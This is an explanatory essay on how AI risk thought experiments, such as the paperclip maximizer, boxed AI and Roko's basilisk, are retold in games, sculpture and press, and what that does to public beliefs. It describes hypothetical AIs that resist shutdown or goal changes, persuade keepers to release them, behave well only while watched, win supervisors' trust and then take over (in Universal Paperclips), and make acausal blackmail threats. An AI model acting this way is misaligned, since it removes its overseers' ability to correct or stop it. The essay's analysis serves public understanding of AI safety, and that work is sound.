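# How AI risk thought experiments change in popular art and media, and what those changes do to public and policy beliefs

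## What the thought experiments were built to show

Philosophers, AI researchers and writers on internet forums have often used short imagined cases to argue about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. The best known are the boxed AI, the paperclip maximizer and Roko's basilisk. Game designers, songwriters, film-makers, sculptors and novelists have since retold these cases, so a person can know the paperclip maximizer well without having read any of the philosophy behind it. Telling which retellings keep the original reasoning and which replace it takes some knowledge of that reasoning.

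A thought experiment is an imagined case built to test or illustrate one argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) describes a common pattern in which we imagine a situation, let it run, see what happens and draw a conclusion. The Roman poet Lucretius imagined throwing a spear at the edge of the universe. If the spear flies on, there was no edge; if it bounces back, something beyond the supposed edge must have stopped it. Lucretius concluded that space is infinite. A case this vivid can convince people for centuries, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a circle has no edge and is still finite in length.

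People often turn to thought experiments when a real experiment would be technically impossible, too expensive or wrong. Writers on AI risk had to argue from imagined cases because the thing they worried about, superintelligence, did not exist, which left them with no examples to study and no accident records to consult. A superintelligence is a machine intellect that far outperforms the best humans in practically every field. Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* excludes the chess computer Deep Blue from this definition because it is too narrow. It also excludes the scientific community, which achieves more than any one person but is not a single mind that someone could talk to. As late as April 2026, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the safety of advanced AI, told The Tech (2026), the student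 newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that he did not know how long "the really smart AIs" would take to arrive.

### The cases

The boxed AI is a superintelligence that its makers keep on an isolated computer, where it can only exchange typed messages with its keepers. Bostrom thought it might still escape by persuading a keeper to release it. He was responding to the idea that people could build a superintelligence and simply lock it up.

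The paperclip maximizer is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the earth, and then growing regions of space, into paperclip factories, without any hostility toward people. In Bostrom's 2003 paper, the disaster starts when well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing its goal.

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment that a user called Roko posted in 2010 on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. In it, a future superintelligence punishes people who knew it might one day exist but did not help create it. People who did not know are safe, so hearing about the thought experiment seems to put a person in danger. It is therefore named after the basilisk, a mythical beast whose glance kills.

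These cases leave much of the policy question open. Bostrom ended the 2003 paper by recommending that people build superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, because it could help against other threats such as war fought with advanced nanotechnology. Soares, who shares most of Bostrom's premises about goals, told The Tech that development should stop. Both draw a narrower lesson from the paperclip example, that the first goals of a very powerful machine matter enormously and that good intentions do not guarantee its makers will get them right.

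### The ideas behind them

An AI system that pursues goals its makers did not intend is misaligned. In outer misalignment, the makers specified the wrong goal, as when a call centre pays staff by the number of calls they finish and gets very short calls. In inner misalignment, the makers specified or trained for one goal but the system acquired another, as when a puppy that gets treats for staying off the sofa learns to stay off it only while someone is watching.

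In *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, a talk at Google, Soares (2017) explained both problems without using these names. His example of the inner problem was human evolution. Natural selection rewarded only the passing on of genes, yet it produced creatures who value love, justice and good food for their own sake, and who use birth control. Soares argued that if people train a machine by rewarding results and never look at what has formed inside it, they should expect a similar mismatch once the machine is in situations unlike its training.

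The paperclip maximizer, a highly intelligent machine with a trivial goal, relies on orthogonality, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. A locksmith's skill, for example, can serve homeowners or burglars. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the claim and defended it against the objection that such an intelligent machine would see that paperclips are not worth the trouble. By intelligence, Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. Even if there are moral facts, and even if anyone who fully grasped them would act on them, a machine might plan superbly and still lack the ability to grasp them. Readers who think that planning so well requires moral understanding will find the paperclip maximizer incoherent, however detailed the scenario. Orthogonality is also only a claim about what is possible, not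 about how likely anyone is to build such a machine, though Bostrom did add that a simple goal would be easier to build in than a human-like set of values.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources and staying switched on. Someone who wants to sail round the world and someone who wants to open a bakery both start by saving money. In the 2012 paper, Bostrom argued that an agent can do more for its goal if it continues to exist, so even a machine that places no value on its own existence has a reason to protect itself. It also has a reason to keep its goal from being changed, since a machine with a new goal would stop working for the old one. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" for these tendencies because it suggests an inner urge, and people file their tax returns without having an urge to do so.

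The last idea is the intelligence explosion, in which an AI's abilities grow rapidly as it improves its own design or that of its successors, with each improvement helping to produce the next. The University of Cambridge's *Living with artificial intelligence* puts the threshold at the point where machines become better than people at designing smarter machines. In 2003, Bostrom thought the step from roughly human ability to superintelligence might take days. Without something like this, the paperclip story is much less threatening, because the owners of a slowly improving paperclip machine would have time to notice and correct the mistake.

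### Human traits, and some older stories

In the 2003 paper, Bostrom also warned that giving human traits to superintelligence is "a most fecund source of misconceptions", and the warning applies to every later retelling. An artificial mind need not want freedom or resent its work, and it may make mistakes that even the most hapless human would avoid. In 2012 he traced the habit to everyday speech, in which people say a vending machine is "thinking" about the hot chocolate or a car "didn't want" to start. He also borrowed an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who pointed to old pulp magazine covers on which giant insects carry off women in torn dresses. The artists had assumed the insects would share their attraction to women. An AI could be stranger than such an insect, which would have evolved and so would probably care about food, injury and offspring. But Bostrom allowed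 that a digital mind copied from a human brain might inherit human motives.

Similar stories had been told long before. In the Greek myth, King Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, then finds that he cannot eat. AISafety.info, a site that introduces AI safety to newcomers, groups Midas with literal-minded genies, some golems and the Sorcerer's Apprentice as tales whose characters get what they literally ask for, with consequences they did not foresee. It treats these tales as illustrations of outer misalignment and cautions against using them as arguments. It also notes the objection, still disputed, that today's language models seem to understand what people mean, so the literal genie may be a poor guide to them. Bostrom partly anticipated this in 2003, when he suggested that a superintelligence could help work out the real intention behind a request. The remaining worry is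 that an AI could understand a request perfectly and not care what the person intended.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, had already used such tales to argue about real technology. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) retells "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by W. W. Jacobs in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death at work. It also describes a bottle factory with instructions to maximize output, whose owner may be bankrupt before he learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. Magic in these tales grants wishes literally, and Wiener expected automation to follow instructions the same way. In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), he applied the point to war, arguing that a machine set to win a war game will pursue victory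 even if its own side is exterminated, unless someone has written survival into the definition of victory.

Wiener also cited the fisherman in the *Arabian Nights* who frees a jinni from a sealed jar, but that story supports a different lesson from the £200 wish. The danger comes from the jinni's resentment rather than from a misread wish. After long ages in the jar, he has decided to kill whoever lets him out, and the fisherman survives by tricking him into climbing back in.

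Fiction borrowed from Wiener in turn. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Wiener, Norbert* lists two short stories he published as W. Norbert, one of them called "The Miracle of the Broom Closet" (1952), and names *God & Golem, Inc.* as an influence on Frank Herbert's novel *Destination: Void* (1966), which adopts Wiener's vocabulary. Stories were therefore part of the material for the thought experiments from the start.

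### Four questions

We can compare versions of a case by asking four questions. What is the machine's goal, and how did it come to have that goal? Why does the machine harm people? Why can nobody stop it? What would have prevented the harm?

The Sorcerer's Apprentice is a good first case because it has been retold so many times. The Greek satirist Lucian wrote a version in the late second century, which *Egyptian wisdom* gives in English. In it, a man overhears a three-syllable spell and uses it to make a pestle carry water, but the pestle keeps going when he tells it to stop. Goethe's ballad *Der Zauberlehrling* (1797) replaced the pestle with a broom. Walt Disney's film *Fantasia* (1940) cast Mickey Mouse as the apprentice, and Soares used the film in the 2017 talk, treating the broom as a computer program.

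| | Goethe's ballad | Soares's account of *Fantasia* |
|---|---|---|
| What does it want, and how did it come to want it? | To fetch water, because the apprentice ordered it to | The highest possible chance that the cauldron is full, because Mickey wrote that score into its program |
| Why does it harm people? | The order has no stopping point | The score omits everything else Mickey cares about, and a little more certainty is always worth another pail |
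| Why can nobody stop it? | The apprentice has forgotten the word, and when he splits the broom both halves go on working | A capable system can foresee that a shutdown would lower its score, so it has a reason to prevent one |
| What would have prevented the harm? | The master's presence, or a better memory | A goal that gives the system no reason to interfere with its off switch, which nobody in 2017 knew how to write in full |

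Lucian's pestle becomes a broom in Goethe's version, but all four answers stay the same. Soares keeps the broom and the flood but changes the last two answers. Goethe's apprentice lacks a password. According to lecture notes from Aberystwyth University, the created thing in this family of tales likewise has no will of its own, and people do bring it back under control. Soares's Mickey faces a machine with a reason to resist him, and no master can fix that by arriving and saying the right words. Wiener had already distrusted the master's return, which he called a deus ex machina. The return is an early magic-fix ending, in which a single device, act or change of heart removes the danger without solving the problem that caused it.

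Changes to a case therefore differ in kind, and philosophers have run into the same difficulty with their own examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Frank Jackson's Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived in a colourless room. When she is shown a red tomato, she seems to learn something new, which suggests that the physical facts leave something out. In Daniel Dennett's version, she is shown a blue banana and spots the trick at once because she already knows what a banana should look like. Replacing the tomato with a red rose would not have affected Jackson's argument. Dennett's version reverses the argument because Mary reacts differently, not because the fruit is different.

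The philosopher John Norton goes further and holds that every thought experiment is a disguised argument, whose picturesque details may help the reader but are strictly unnecessary. Critics reply that a thought experiment loses its force when it is reduced to premises. A game or a song nearly always needs characters and a setting, but it can change them freely, trading paperclips for postage stamps or a laboratory for a kitchen, without affecting the reasoning. A change is a loss only when it alters the argument, and one of the four answers will usually show when it has.

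Soares told Nautilus' *Scary AI Is More "Fantasia" Than "Terminator"* (2018) that Mickey's broom carries out its task all too well, rather than rebelling or acquiring a will of its own. If a film-maker gave the broom a grudge, the flood would look the same on screen, but Mickey would have to appease or defeat the broom, and writing a better instruction would not help. This damaging change is villain framing, the replacement of an indifferent or mistaken machine with one that hates, resents or wants to rule people.

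## The paperclip maximizer: from e-mail to game and sculpture

Since 2003, the paperclip maximizer has appeared on mailing lists and in a philosophy paper, a popular book, a browser game and a sculpture. In nearly all of these, the machine harms people because they are in its way or are made of material it can use. The versions differ most in how the machine gets the goal of making paperclips. Yudkowsky, one of the first people to use the example, has complained that popular retellings replaced his lesson with a false one, but the surviving texts support only part of that complaint.

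### Two texts from 2003

On 11 March 2003, in a thread titled "who cares if humanity is doomed", Yudkowsky wrote to the Extropians mailing list, whose members were optimists about life extension, space travel and other future technology. He described the kind of hostile AI that disturbed him as a "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that this goal looks stupid to us only because we bring our whole moral outlook to it. A machine without that outlook would have no reason to find its goal stupid, however well it could calculate. Bostrom named this claim the orthogonality thesis nine years later.

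The remark is very short. It has no factory and no owner, and it leaves open how the machine came by its goal.

Bostrom presented *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* at a conference in Baden-Baden that summer, about five months after Yudkowsky's message. He cited Yudkowsky on boxed AIs and friendly AI, but credited nobody for the paperclips. Authors usually submit conference papers months ahead, so the dates don't show who thought of the example first. Yudkowsky believes he did, and in February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find an older message in which he remembered describing an AI whose goal is most efficiently met by tiny molecules shaped like paperclips. A search of the archives of Extropians and SL4, a second list that Yudkowsky founded, found no mention of paperclips before March 2003.

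Bostrom used paperclips twice in the paper, for two different purposes. They first appear in a list of ways a superintelligence might be unlike a person. Bostrom wrote that its highest goal could be to serve humanity, or equally could be something "completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible, and that it would then resist any attempt to change that goal. Here the paperclips are only an example of a possible goal, and the passage doesn't describe an accident.

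The paperclips return three sections later, where Bostrom asks how the makers of a superintelligence could fail to make it care about people in general. They might deliberately build it to serve only themselves, or a well-meaning team might make a mistake in designing its goals and end up with the paperclip machine. Bostrom adds a subtler result, a world that we would now judge desirable but that turns out to lack things essential to human flourishing. Retellings have mostly kept the paperclips and dropped the selfish makers and the false utopia, although both are easier to imagine happening.

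They have also dropped a hopeful argument. Bostrom held that a superintelligence with a friendly top goal could be relied on to stay friendly, for the same reason that the paperclip machine keeps pursuing paperclips. Someone who truly cares about you will not choose to become a person who wants to hurt you, because he would see that as a bad outcome. Bostrom put so much weight on getting the first goal right because a superintelligence would keep that goal, whether it was dangerous or friendly.

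A later definition makes the stubbornness easier to see. Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, gave the machine a utility function, a rule that assigns a score to every possible future. Its score is the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. If *n* paperclips last *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on up to *tₙ* seconds, then

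U = *t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *tₙ*

and the machine takes whichever action it expects to give the highest U. A thousand paperclips that last a year score the same as one that lasts a thousand years. The machine needn't be all-knowing or consider every action. It only has to prefer, among the actions whose consequences it has worked out, the one that it expects to lead to more paperclips.

Suppose the paperclip maximizer's owner offers to reprogram it to care about people. The machine estimates U for the future in which it accepts, finds fewer paperclips there, and refuses. It refuses an offer to switch it off for the same reason. Neither refusal requires it to dislike its owner or fear death, because its calculation includes no such motives.

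### From a design mistake to an order

The version that most people know comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), where an AI that manages a factory is "given the final goal of maximizing the manufacturing of paperclips" and converts the earth and then much of the observable universe into paperclips. This AI does what it was told to do, whereas the programmers in the 2003 paper made an unspecified mistake, and nothing in the paper suggests that they wanted paperclips at all.

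In the same chapter, Bostrom considered the obvious fix of asking for a limited number of paperclips. If the goal is to make at least a million, the AI still can't be completely certain after the millionth that it has counted correctly, and it loses nothing by making more or by building better instruments to check. Mickey's broom had the same problem, since another pail always made it a little more certain. A cap on production therefore wouldn't make the machine safe, and the factory story is less simple-minded than it sounds.

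Journalists repeated the order but usually left out the cap. *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, a 2014 press article that Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk republished, begins with a machine "programmed" to get as many paperclips as possible. It collects them, then buys and steals them, and the article sums up the story as "'Harmless' goal, bad programming, end of the human race". TDWI's *Paperclips and the End of the World* (2026), written for people who work with data, combines ideas from different texts into one story and attributes it all to Bostrom in 2003. In its version, an AI "given a single goal" resists being shut down, and people are raw material because of their atoms. The point about atoms comes from Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2008 that an AI could have another use for the atoms you are made of without hating or loving you. The machine in the 2003 paper resists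 changes to its goal, which is similar to resisting shutdown but not the same.

The example also spread as a joke and an in-group symbol. Writers on LessWrong often called the machine Clippy, after the animated paperclip that offered help in old versions of Microsoft Office, and Gwern Branwen's 2022 short story about an AI takeover borrows its title from that assistant's stock greeting. The video maker Rob Miles, following a blog post by Soares, told the story with a stamp collector instead, without changing the reasoning. In 2023 pranksters sent thousands of paperclips to OpenAI's offices as a warning, and newspapers understood the reference.

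### The quarrel over the lesson

In October 2022 Yudkowsky complained on Twitter that people had misunderstood the paperclip thought experiment. He answered one reply with "this is exactly the misunderstanding I'm complaining about" and called the lesson people usually draw "false and not valuable". He objects to the reading that the first powerful AI might appear in a paperclip factory and, because AIs mechanically carry out orders, do what its owners intended, but to excess. He defends the reading that if we hand the future to just any superintelligence, the world that best satisfies its goal may be almost worthless even to a very broad-minded person.

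LessWrong's editors then rewrote the forum's reference entry on the subject. By April 2023 it was titled *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* and described an AI that fills the universe with tiny molecular squiggles that happen to look like paperclips. According to a historical note in the entry, many readers had taken the example to be about outer misalignment, but Yudkowsky originally meant it to illustrate inner misalignment, in which people give an AI one goal and its internal processes settle on another that looks arbitrary to us.

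The edit history of LessWrong's *Paperclip Maximizer* shows that its editors were less sure of the idea's origin and intended lesson than the finished note might suggest. The entry first credited Bostrom with the idea, then conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and finally Yudkowsky's message to the Extropians list. An early draft of the note declared that "the originally intended lesson" was about inner misalignment. Someone later changed this to say that Yudkowsky "has since stated" so. The revised wording is more careful because it reports what he remembers intending and leaves open whether a reader in 2003 could have known it.

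A reader in 2003 could hardly have known this. Yudkowsky's March message is about how strange a goal can be, and it doesn't explain how a machine might acquire one. Bostrom's programmers make a mistake "in designing its goal system", which could include a goal that nobody intended but more naturally suggests that they wrote the wrong one. Bostrom then ended the passage by telling readers to be careful what they wish for from a superintelligence, because they might get it. An attentive reader could therefore reasonably have been reminded of Midas and the genies.

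Yudkowsky's next known use of the example doesn't support his case much either. In *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, a 2004 message to SL4, he was arguing with Keith Henson about whether an AI spread across several galaxies would come into conflict with itself. Henson suggested that a paperclip machine might think about what paperclips are for, see that report covers do the job better, and reconsider. Yudkowsky asked why that would matter to a mind that only wants paperclips. He added that if you want anything else yourself, "you should not build a paperclip optimization process, of course". Here the builder's error is choosing that goal.

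The terms inner and outer alignment only came into use around 2019, and Yudkowsky may well have had the mechanism in mind in 2003 without writing it down. In December 2018, he said the example was about a complete failure of alignment that leaves a superintelligence with a goal that seems "randomly-rolled" from our point of view. This is some evidence that the 2022 complaint was not an afterthought. But he said it fifteen years after the texts in question, and the earlier message that might settle the matter is still lost.

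The charge against popularisers is weaker still. The order to make paperclips entered the story through Bostrom's book, and journalists in 2014 repeated it accurately. LessWrong, the story's home forum, told it much the same way. In an older copy of the forum's *Paperclip maximizer* entry, the editors explained that they had chosen paperclips because such a goal was "very unlikely to be implemented", which assumes that someone would have to implement it. Like Bostrom, they also gave the AI a goal without explaining where it came from. If there was a distortion, specialists introduced it and did little to correct it for a decade.

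The dispute still matters because the two stories call for different remedies. If the danger comes from the order given to the machine, people should write better orders or have the machine work out what they meant. But a perfect order would not help if the danger comes from a goal that forms during training. Developers would then need some way to control, or at least see, what training had produced. A policymaker who has heard only the factory story could reasonably conclude that carefully worded orders are enough.

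Several LessWrong users still defended the factory story. One objected to the renaming because a machine told to make paperclips and a machine that ends up wanting squiggles are different ideas, even if they share an origin. Another thought the older story worked well for newcomers, and asked where anyone had argued that tiny squiggles are the most likely outcome. A third pointed out that the factory story still illustrates a true point, that a powerful optimizer will exploit any gap between what you asked for and what you wanted, so goals have to be specified with a precision that people rarely achieve. Wiener made this point about automation long ago, and outer misalignment is still a problem even though inner misalignment is one too.

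Other users objected that nobody is going to build a superintelligence and tell it to make as many paperclips as possible. A sensible listener may notice this and dismiss the risk along with the story. The same listener would find it harder to dismiss a system that was trained to do something useful but ended up with an odd goal. One forum writer partly blamed repetition, arguing that if people had explained the idea with many different examples, each listener's mistakes would have tended to cancel out, but twenty years of paperclips had reinforced a single mistake.

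### Playing the machine

Frank Lantz, a game designer at New York University, released *Universal Paperclips* on 9 October 2017. It is a clicker, or incremental game, in which the player repeatedly spends a currency on upgrades that bring in more of it. Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk*, a 2017 essay on the game, traces it to the passage in *Superintelligence*. Lantz kept little of the factory manager's story, and the player takes the role of the AI. The screen is almost all text and numbers, and at first it holds little more than a button for making a paperclip.

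The player clicks to make paperclips, sells them, and sets a price that balances demand against stock. A few dollars buys an AutoClipper, which makes clips automatically, and the player then has to keep up the supply of wire and the demand for clips. Marketing starts with a slogan and a catchy jingle and moves on to "neuro-resonant frequencies" that influence consumers. The player can also trade shares and buy out the main competitor. A player who runs out of both wire and money can beg the supervisors for more wire, but loses one unit of trust.

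Trust is the most original idea in the game. The human supervisors grant it when production reaches certain totals, which include 21,000, 34,000, 55,000 and 89,000 clips, each the sum of the previous two, according to the players' wiki on Fandom. The player exchanges trust for processors and memory, so the AI becomes smarter with its supervisors' permission. The AI can also earn trust by being useful. One project, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, is named after Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if we knew more and thought better. In the game, it earns one unit of trust and unlocks four larger awards of trust.

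Curing cancer earns the player 10 units of trust, world peace 12, solving global warming 15, and curing male baldness 20. Together these provide 57 of the 100 units needed to release the HypnoDrones, which the game's text describes as "autonomous aerial brand ambassadors". The player can make up the last of the difference with cash gifts to the supervisors, each twice as expensive as the one before. Releasing the drones uses up all 100 units. Money, customers and human trust then disappear from the screen, and people are never mentioned again.

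The second stage is about electricity. Drones gather matter and turn it into wire, factories turn the wire into clips, and solar farms power the whole system. The factories are made of paperclips. When the earth has run out of material, the player needs 5 octillion clips (a five followed by 27 zeros) and a large store of energy to leave. The player then launches von Neumann probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from whatever they find, and adjusts their speed, copying rate, resistance to hazards and several other traits.

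The player must now grant trust to the probes. Some of them undergo "value drift" and stop putting paperclips first. Once there are a million of these Drifters, the probes can learn to fight, and the player may later spend 50 nonillion clips on a monument to the fallen. Value drift is the closest thing in the game to inner misalignment. The player built every probe to make paperclips but cannot choose what the Drifters want, and so faces the same problem the supervisors had.

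When the universe contains nothing but paperclips, the Emperor of Drift writes to the player through a series of on-screen upgrades, saying "We speak to you from deep inside yourself". He says that the Drifters have lost, but that no matter is left and so no purpose, and he offers exile in a new world. A player who accepts starts again with a small advantage, such as 10 per cent more demand for paperclips. Refusing wipes out the Drifters, and the player then takes apart the probes, the swarm of drones, the factories and the computers, each for a few more clips, until only the original button remains. In a forum post on TouchArcade, a site about mobile games, the designer explained that he wanted a fairly short game with an ending, unlike *Kittens Game*, which people play for years.

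The game's ending explores what a maximizer does when it has finished, a question Bostrom and Yudkowsky had not taken up. Vice's review described the refusal as close to body horror and as proof that optimization is a paradox, since the machine must destroy its power to make paperclips in order to make the last ones. A real maximizer would face no paradox, because factories are only a means to paperclips, and once they have nothing left to convert, they are more useful as wire. Under Yudkowsky's definition, which also counts how long each clip lasts, a careful maximizer might keep a few probes to guard the pile. The player is the one who grieves, having spent hours building the factories and come to like them.

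Players want the paperclip count to go up, a desire that an essay has trouble supplying. Lantz told Vice that people who get pulled into an addictive game feel what it is like when an arbitrary goal takes them over completely. A reader of Bostrom can accept that a mind might care only about paperclips and still find it hard to picture. A player who cures cancer because it is worth 10 trust, and is a little annoyed that curing baldness is worth more, has briefly been in something like that position. The player's desire also comes from the counter and its rewards rather than from an order, which puts the experience closer to the lesson that Yudkowsky defends than to the factory story.

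The player resembles the machine only up to a point. The Vice reviewer felt slightly scared while cackling at the audacity of it all, but the machine would feel neither fear nor amusement. A player always has human values to return to, and the thrill depends on knowing that the paperclips are not worth the destruction. The review is also one enthusiast's account. It shows that the game can teach the idea to somebody who already knows Bostrom, but it is little evidence about players who don't.

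The game also changes some of the reasoning. People let the machine continue because they gain by trusting it. It improves their lives, they give it more power, and refusing never looks sensible. This is more persuasive than the 2003 paper's sudden leap to superintelligence, and it needs no rapid intelligence explosion. Progress in the game is slow and uneven. The Vice reviewer pointed out that the wrong upgrades can leave a player waiting for days, which would give a supervisor plenty of time to notice something. Lantz then finishes the takeover with mass-hypnosis drones instead of an argument for how it could happen. In an essay, a critic would ask how the drones could work, but a player who has been saving up for them uses them without asking.

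The game also never explains why its AI makes paperclips, so the question at the centre of the quarrel doesn't arise. The deaths happen off screen. The reviewer imagined robots dismantling whole civilizations while the image of a paperclip spread across the galaxy as a warning, but noted that players see only numbers going up. This may be the most faithful thing about the game, since the screen leaves out harm because the AI's objective does. A player who wants to know what happened to everybody has to stop playing and think about it.

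### A machine that says sorry

The Misalignment Museum opened in San Francisco in 2023, after its organisers worked out the idea in a 2022 storyboard. The museum is set in a future in which an AI has killed most of humanity, realised that this was wrong, and built the museum as a memorial and an apology. The exhibition's motto is "Sorry for killing most of humanity". One of the best-known pieces is *Paperclip Embrace*, two human busts holding each other, made of about 15,000 paperclips.

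The sculpture can be read on its own as an illustration of Bostrom's scenario, with human beings as raw material, but its shape contradicts that scenario. A paperclip maximizer would gain nothing by arranging its clips into an embrace, because the shape doesn't add to the number of clips. Whoever made these figures valued something other than paperclips and remembered what people were like. In the museum's story, the maker is the repentant AI, so the embrace fits the exhibition.

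The four questions show where each version parts from the others.

| Version | What does it want, and how did it come to want it? | Why does it harm people? | Why can nobody stop it? | What would have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's message, March 2003 | Endless paperclips; origin left open | It cares about nothing else | Left open | Left open |
| Bostrom's paper, 2003 | As many paperclips as possible, after a well-meaning team's design mistake | It turns the earth into paperclip factories | It has no rival and resists any change to its goal | A goal of benefiting everyone, built in from the start |
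| *Superintelligence*, 2014 | Maximum output, because that is the goal it was given | As in 2003 | As in 2003 | A better goal; a production limit is not enough |
| Squiggle maximizer, 2023 | Something nearly worthless that formed inside it while its makers aimed at something else | It uses up resources that people need | It improves itself far beyond human ability | Control over which goals training produces |
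| *Universal Paperclips*, 2017 | A higher number; no origin given | People vanish from view once they are no longer useful | Supervisors trade control for cures and cash, then the HypnoDrones arrive | Supervisors who withheld their trust |
| Misalignment Museum, 2023 | Left open, but it later cares about people | It made what it now considers a mistake | Left open | An earlier change of heart |

The museum's version is the only one in which the machine's attitude to people changes. Bostrom's argument about friendship explains why this is hard to reconcile with the other versions. A machine that cared only about paperclips would not choose to start caring about its victims, because it would then make fewer paperclips. It also could not regard the killing as a mistake, since the killing succeeded by its own standard. It could apologize only as a tactic, for instance to calm any survivors it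 still had a use for.

The 2003 paper partly supports the museum's premise. Bostrom thought a superintelligence would do ethics better than human thinkers, to the extent that ethics is a matter of finding correct answers by reasoning. An AI might then work out that killing people was wrong. But he treated knowing the answer and acting on it as separate, which is why he wanted the AI to be given the right goal at the start. The museum's AI has to do both, and the premise does not explain how it came to act on what it knew.

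The apology could be sincere if the AI had cared about people from the start and had killed them because of a mistaken belief, such as a wrong prediction about what some drastic plan would do. It could then learn the truth and be sorry without any change in its goals. Better information would have saved everyone, and its makers would have needed to keep it from acting on its plans until somebody had checked them. This story is coherent, and a visitor could learn from it, but the paperclip maximizer kills people because of its goal, not because it has its facts wrong.

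## Roko's basilisk: from forum post to pop song

Unlike the paperclip maximizer, which kills people because it doesn't care about them, the AI in Roko's basilisk cares about people and would torture some of them to save many others. Most popular versions of the basilisk drop this motive, and an all-powerful machine simply punishes anyone who failed to serve it.

### The post of July 2010

Roko published the argument on 23 July 2010, in a LessWrong post for people who gave money to prevent human extinction, or felt they should. The day before, he had written about donors whose partners had threatened to leave them over how much they gave. The AI in his argument is the one many of his readers hoped to build. It would act on coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's idea of what humanity would want on reflection.

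LessWrong and RationalWiki, a site that debunks fringe ideas, each have a reference article titled *Roko's basilisk* that quotes the central passage. The reasoning, with its gaps filled in, is as follows.

1. One day there will be a superintelligence with good values, able to prevent death and hunger on an enormous scale.
2. About 150,000 people die every day. The AI could have saved many of them if it had arrived sooner, so it has a moral reason to want to have been built earlier.
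3. People alive today can bring that date forward, mainly by giving money to the right research.
4. Some of these people can work out what such an AI would do. If they expect it to punish everyone who knew about the danger of extinction and gave too little, they will give more.
5. The AI therefore has a reason to be the kind of AI that punishes. If the guilty have died by then, it can simulate copies of them and punish the copies.

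The threat works only on people who have thought about it, because only they can predict the punishment and be swayed by it. Roko pictured "a world of fun and plenty" for those who had ignored the danger of extinction, and a living hell for many who had tried to prevent it, perhaps the less generous half of the donors. He admitted that punishing the AI's own supporters was unjust, but thought it was the kind of injustice that utilitarian reasoning recommends.

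Roko wanted the designers to replace coherent extrapolated volition with a goal under which the AI could not punish the people trying to help. He did not conclude that people should obey it. When a commenter objected that such threats would bring an angry mob to the gates of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), Roko answered that he was on the mob's side.

He also offered worried donors a cheap way to meet the AI's demand. They could buy a lottery ticket after firmly deciding to donate any winnings. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome happens in some branch of the universe, so the buyer would win in at least one branch and donate the money there.

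### Influence without contact

The future cannot cause the past, so it is hard to see how an AI that doesn't exist yet could pressure anybody. Roko relied on a dispute in decision theory, the study of what it is rational to choose. The dispute is easiest to explain with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $10. If both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other player gets nothing.

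Defecting pays more whatever the other player does. You get $15 instead of $10 if they cooperate, and $1 instead of nothing if they defect. But suppose the other player is an exact copy of you, who will reason as you do and reach the same decision. Then either you both get $10 or you both get $1, so you should cooperate, even though neither of you can affect the other.

The copy needn't be perfect. If *p* is the chance that the other player's choice matches yours, the average winnings are

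cooperate: 10*p*
defect: *p* + 15(1 − *p*) = 15 − 14*p*

and cooperation pays better once *p* is above 62.5 per cent. Causal decision theory, the standard view, ignores this link because your choice doesn't cause the other player's. Yudkowsky proposed an alternative, timeless decision theory, in which you choose as if you were settling the result of a way of reasoning that may be running in several places at once. Two agents who both reason like this, and know it of each other, could cooperate across any distance in space or time.

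Roko replaced cooperation with blackmail. LessWrong's editors explain the case with Alice, who is alive now, and Bob, the later AI. Suppose Alice loses 10 by giving money and would lose 100 if punished. Bob gains 50 from her gift and loses 1 by carrying out a punishment.

| | Alice gives | Alice does not give |
|---|---|---|
| Bob punishes those who don't give | Alice −10, Bob +50 | Alice −100, Bob −1 |
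| Bob never punishes | Alice −10, Bob +50 | Alice 0, Bob 0 |

Alice gives if she is certain that Bob punishes, since losing 10 is better than losing 100, and keeps her money if she is certain that he doesn't. If Bob can count on Alice to predict his policy and respond to it, he does better with a policy of punishing, which earns him 50 instead of 0. He never has to carry out the threat or even send it. Anyone who could be in Alice's position is therefore in danger as soon as she understands the table.

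### Why most people who understand it reject it

By the time Bob exists, Alice has already given or not given, so punishing her would lower his payoff by 1 without changing what she did. Commenters on LessWrong made this objection immediately. It is decisive against an AI that follows causal decision theory, but weaker against one that follows Yudkowsky's theory, because that AI might stick to a policy for what the policy achieves when others predict it.

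Alice can also have a policy, which is to ignore all threats of this kind, whatever she expects Bob to do. Bob then can't get 50 from her. He can only choose between −1 and 0, so he does best never to punish, and Alice keeps her money. Yudkowsky recommended this in his first reply to Roko, writing that people should accept remote deals of this kind that benefit both sides and ignore all the blackmail.

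The refusal has to be firm. If Bob had to treat a large crowd of Alices alike, the threat would be worth making once more than one in 51 of them gave in. But as RationalWiki points out, an AI that can't predict who will refuse doesn't know people well enough to build faithful copies of them, and without the copies it has nobody to punish. LessWrong acknowledges that nobody has yet given a full formal account of how rational agents escape blackmail. In a forum debate called *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, one participant was content to ignore this blackmail for the same reason that people ignore ordinary blackmail.

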